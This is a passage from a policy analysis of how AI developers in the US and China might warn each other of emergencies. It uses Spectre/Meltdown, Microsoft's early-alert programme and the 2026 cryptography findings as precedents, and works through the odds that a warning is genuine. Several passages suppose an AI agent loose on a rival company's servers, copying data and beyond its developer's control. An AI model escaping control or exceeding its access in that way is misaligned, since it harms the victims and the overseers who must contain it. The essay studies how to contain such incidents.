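The figures are invented, and no manager could estimate them accurately during an emergency, but most changes to them would not alter the pattern in the last row. Victims have plenty of reason to call, while the developer that caused the trouble has much less, even though it may be the only one that knows what is happening. An emergency desk should therefore expect most of its genuine calls to come from victims asking whether an agent belongs to the company. A researcher who finds a flaw in a competitor's model has perhaps the weakest motive to call, because his employer bears almost none of the harm and might even gain customers as a result. But he also has little to lose by calling, since he has nothing to confess.

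Courts could raise the caller's share of the harm by making developers pay for more of the damage their agents do. With a 15 per cent share, the company in the example calls. But heavier liability also makes a leaked admission more expensive, so the company could still decide not to call. Reducing the damages for a developer that promptly warned its victim would avoid this. A legal safe harbour for the message would help with lawsuits, but not with investors or angry members of Congress.

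Developers can also change the calculation by agreeing in advance to warn one another. Suppose that staying silent would end the agreement, and that the company sees a 10 per cent chance of later becoming a victim itself, in which case a warning would save it $60 million, as in the last row of the table. Keeping the agreement is then worth $6 million to the company. Added to the original $5 million, that just outweighs the expected cost of a leak. This works only if other members are likely to discover the silence, which is one more reason to review incidents together afterwards.

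### Intel warned its customers before Washington

In June 2017 a member of Google's Project Zero security team found flaws in computer processors, including Intel's, that could let an attacker steal data from cloud computers. The flaws became known as Spectre and Meltdown. Intel worked on fixes for months with Google, large computer makers and cloud companies, and planned to announce them on 9 January 2018, but the news got out on 3 January. *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, a *Wall Street Journal* story carried by Fox Business, reported that the Chinese computer maker Lenovo had received advance notice. Alibaba had too, according to a person familiar with the company. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had not known about them either.

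Intel gave two explanations for not telling the government about the flaws. A spokesman said the company had intended to but ran out of time when the story broke early. According to AppleInsider, Intel said in letters to Congress that it had not informed the government's computer emergency team when it learned of the flaws because hackers had not exploited them. Both could be true if Intel had meant to wait until shortly before the planned announcement.

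Intel's reason for telling the large customers is easier to understand, because they had machines to repair. Lenovo had advice ready for its own customers on the day the news broke. Joyent, a smaller cloud company without advance notice, was still catching up weeks later, and its chief technology officer complained that others had had "a six-month head start". Intel bore a large share of the harm, since it made the chips and the companies it warned were its customers. An AI developer that sells nothing to Alibaba would have less to gain from warning it.

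Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, said it was a "near certainty" that Beijing knew of Intel's conversations with its Chinese partners. Alibaba's cloud unit called the idea that it had shared the information with the authorities "speculative and baseless", and Lenovo pointed to its non-disclosure agreement. Security researchers saw no evidence that anyone had misused the information, though an intelligence agency that used it well would have left little evidence.

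The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in July 2018, at which Intel declined to testify. The committee's chairman, John Thune, said that Huawei had also known about the flaws before the public did. According to CyberScoop, he said Huawei's involvement was "perhaps necessary" but raised questions about security. He called the late or missing notifications "a big mistake". Senator Maggie Hassan wanted to find ways to make the government's equipment suppliers report such flaws to Homeland Security promptly, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). MeriTalk reported that of the twelve large companies the senators had written to, only IBM said it had contacted the government before the news broke.

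Defense One (2018) reports that witnesses at the hearing saw no good way to coordinate a major repair without the Chinese government finding out.

The senators disliked that Huawei got early notice, but they asked for Washington to be told earlier. An American developer that also notified CAISI, the government's AI testing body, when it called Alibaba would avoid much of that criticism. It might still face some, because the hearing took place almost a year before Huawei went on the Entity List, and Congress would probably be less forgiving now.

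### Microsoft kept warning Chinese firms, but told them less

Microsoft uses its Active Protections Program (MAPP) to give security companies around the world early details of flaws in its products, so that they can prepare protections before attackers learn of the flaws. The program has had Chinese members for years. In 2012 Microsoft expelled one of them, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement.

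In July 2025 hackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into dozens of government agencies and companies. Members of Microsoft's early-alert programme had heard about the flaws before the public, and some specialists suspected that one of them had leaked the details. Beijing denied any involvement, according to Kaohoon International's *Microsoft Limits Chinese Access to Early Alert for Cybersecurity Breach*. Nobody had publicly proved a leak when Microsoft changed the programme's rules.

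The new limits apply to members in countries "where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", a Microsoft spokesman said in Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). China is one of those countries because of its 2021 rules. *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) reports that these members now receive a general written description of a flaw instead of proof-of-concept code, a small program that carries out the attack so that defenders can test their protections. Attackers can easily adapt such code.

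The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank with hawkish views on China, saw the episode as part of a pattern. Its *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) describes China as routinely using flaws in Microsoft's products to attack its targets. Anyone with that view would probably want Microsoft to send Chinese security firms nothing, but Microsoft evidently still saw some value in having them protect its customers.

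The compromise lowers *K*, the harm from a leak, because a leaked description helps an attacker less than leaked code. AI developers could do the same for the riskiest kind of warning. Anthropic could tell Alibaba what kind of request gets past Qwen's safeguards but hold back the exact wording until Anthropic had repaired any similar weakness in Claude. Alibaba would then need time to find the flaw itself. Since Microsoft based its limits on a reporting law, American companies might also send more if China exempted emergency warnings from its rules.

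### The cryptography findings of 2026

The most recent case involves AI developers themselves. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that over the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and CAISI that their models were improving unexpectedly fast at the kind of mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

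On 2 December the NSA publicly urged the operators of sensitive American networks to change their encryption at once. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They wrote that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer forms of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

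Some people outside the American government heard about the discovery early. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, saying that his company had received a briefing. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

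There is no public sign that anyone told China. The joint statement mentions no recipient except the US government. On 4 December China Central Television covered only a separate result that Anthropic had published, a theoretical attack on some post-quantum systems. Three days later a commentary in *Science and Technology Daily*, an official Chinese newspaper, noted that the American side had not disclosed the specific problem and had only called for a move to post-quantum encryption. An American official could have briefed a Chinese one privately without the columnist knowing, but that seems unlikely given how worried American intelligence officials were about Chinese theft.

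Chinese users may well need the warning as much as Americans do. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common families of public-key encryption. China Central Television reported that most online shopping, bank transfers and messages rely on RSA. But a Chinese developer could have done little with a private call. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so there was no agent to stop or account to close, and the useful advice was public by 2 December.

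The episode is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would behave if its agent were loose on Alibaba's servers, but better evidence of whom American developers tell first when a discovery affects national security. If an emergency call included anything the NSA considered sensitive, the company would probably wait for official approval, which would make the call as slow as relaying the message through the two governments.

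Researchers have been more open about systems that nobody yet depends on. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in July how a model had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures, and a new attack on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither finding affected systems in use. In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory used its own model to find weaknesses in three proposed encryption systems and notified their designers, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). The same report credits a model from Zhipu, now called Z.AI, with 56 of the 63 flaws that Chinese models helped find in a set of proposed Chinese standards. A Chinese developer might also discover the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping secret, and would then have to decide whether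 to tell anyone in the United States.

The public warnings also caused some trouble. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly mixed messages that left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the threat was. Bitcoin, which depends on encryption, fell to a two-year low. *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* (Segal, 2026) notes that many people concluded that existing encryption was already at risk, although American agencies had explicitly denied an "immediate and widespread threat".

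Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued that the companies should publish their results instead of hinting at them, unless the results were too dangerous to release. Companies that warn each other privately face a smaller version of the same problem. If OpenAI told Alibaba only that something serious was wrong, Alibaba's staff would have to guess what it was and might guess that American spies were involved.

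### How far to believe a warning

An emergency desk will receive many messages that do not describe real emergencies. Some will come from engineers who have made honest mistakes or strangers looking for secrets, and a competitor might occasionally send one to delay a product. Suppose 1 message in 20 is real. The duty officer runs a quick check, perhaps calling back and comparing one detail with her records. The check passes 90 per cent of real messages and 10 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 messages, 50 are real and 45 of those pass, along with 95 of the 950 others. So about 32 per cent of the 140 messages that pass are real.

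She should therefore assume that a message is probably false even if it has passed the check, but still act on it if the action is minor and easy to undo. In the earlier example, pausing an internal test was worthwhile if there was more than a 1 per cent chance that the caller was right. Since the chance here is 32 per cent, she can also wake a colleague who understands the model and take the other steps her managers let her decide on, such as suspending a matching account for an hour or replacing a stolen key. She should not accuse anyone or send technical details about how a model works.

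In that example, suspending a public service required 80 per cent confidence. A second check of the same quality, if independent of the first, would raise confidence from 32 to 81 per cent, just enough to suspend the service. But requiring messages to pass both checks would reject 19 per cent of the real ones. A failed check is a poor reason to discard a message, because about 0.6 per cent of messages that fail the first check are real, and searching the logs for a server name takes almost no effort.

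The best way to check a warning is to look for evidence of the event itself. If the recipient finds the stolen key or the server name in its own records, it hardly matters whether it trusts the sender.

Someone who wanted the desk to ignore a real warning could first flood it with false ones. If only 1 message in 200 were real, a message that passed the first check would be real about 4 per cent of the time. That chance would still justify pausing a test, but tired staff would probably stop checking messages properly long before the share of real ones fell that low. Limiting the desk to known members makes flooding harder, and the other members would probably question anyone whose alarms kept turning out to be false.

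Probing for secrets is a subtler danger, because even a polite reply reveals something. A spy inside OpenAI's network could arrange for the desk to receive a warning that lists the addresses he is using. If the duty officer replied that OpenAI had already blocked them, he would learn that someone had noticed him, and if she replied that she had found nothing, he would know he could carry on. She should confirm only that she is searching until she has verified the caller, and then discuss what she finds. Even then, she should keep to the items in the message, because a genuine caller may have to pass her answer to a government.

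A warning meant to slow a rival would probably concern a product launch. Suppose Anthropic tells DeepSeek, the day before DeepSeek publishes a new model's weights, that the model explains how to culture a dangerous virus. DeepSeek might reasonably wonder whether the warning was meant to delay the release. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that big American laboratories are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial edge.

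DeepSeek's best response would be to ask for the question that produced the dangerous answer and try it. If the model gives the same answer, Anthropic's motives matter much less. Waiting a day while engineers run the test does little harm, whereas DeepSeek cannot take the weights back once it publishes them. To stop a competitor from raising false alarms before every launch, DeepSeek could refuse to wait any longer without evidence.

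The recipient can also consider whether the message hurts or helps its sender. "Our agent is on your servers" is an embarrassing admission that few companies would invent. A warning that the recipient's model is dangerous could help the sender's business, so it needs more evidence.

### Anthropic and its critics in China

Some people at Chinese developers would be deeply suspicious of the caller. On 13 September 2026, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a personal essay on how people might live alongside superhuman AI. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, reports that Liu feared a future in which a few technology companies control the best AI and everyone else has only weak versions. He wanted the most advanced models to be open and cheap, and wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide them. He compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler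 getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

The essay went viral, and prominent Chinese news outlets covered it sympathetically. Readers in online technology forums mostly agreed with Liu, and some called Anthropic "techno-fascist". DeepSeek neither endorsed the essay nor asked him to take it down.

Zhang finds the comparison with Hitler abhorrent. By her account, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers liberal democracy to authoritarian rule and thinks AI could multiply a country's power enormously. He concludes that democracies should do everything they can to stay ahead, including restricting exports to China. When she described this to a Chinese acquaintance who works around AI, he was baffled that there was nothing more to it. She thinks political analysts in Beijing tend to look for a coordinated plot against China and often miss how sincerely many Americans hold such beliefs.

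But Amodei's sincerity might not reassure DeepSeek. An engineer there who accepted Zhang's explanation would still conclude that Anthropic wants Chinese developers to fall behind, and might distrust any warning from it for that reason. American companies also have suspicions, including that Chinese developers copy their models by training on the output. An Anthropic manager who believes that could easily see a request for technical details as another attempt at copying.

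Both sides nevertheless have an interest in keeping control of their agents. Amodei told the UN Security Council in September that no leader, company or nation could manage AI alone. The next day, at the White House, Xi Jinping said that AI should always remain under human control. According to Roytburg, Sam Altman of OpenAI told the council that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. But Pakistan, a founding member of a Chinese-led organisation for AI cooperation, warned at the same meeting against using safety measures to deny countries technology, a worry that DeepSeek's staff may share.

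Speeches like these are easy to make, so they are weak evidence that anyone would make the call. Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model in July is stronger evidence. Its staff did not have to trust Zhipu, because they ran the model on their own machines. Similarly, Alibaba would not have to trust OpenAI much to look up a server name that OpenAI had sent.

Hostility would matter more when the recipient cannot check a message, such as a promise that an agent has copied no data or that every copy of it has stopped. Anthropic and DeepSeek may be the worst pair to begin with. Liu named Anthropic and OpenAI as the companies he distrusts, but not Google. Google and Alibaba both run large cloud businesses whose customers would suffer if an agent got loose, and they could start with small, checkable messages about stolen keys or hijacked accounts.

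Over time each desk would learn how often the other's warnings were real. If half of one company's past warnings were real, a new one that passes the first check has a 90 per cent chance of being real, whatever the duty officer thinks of that company's chief executive.
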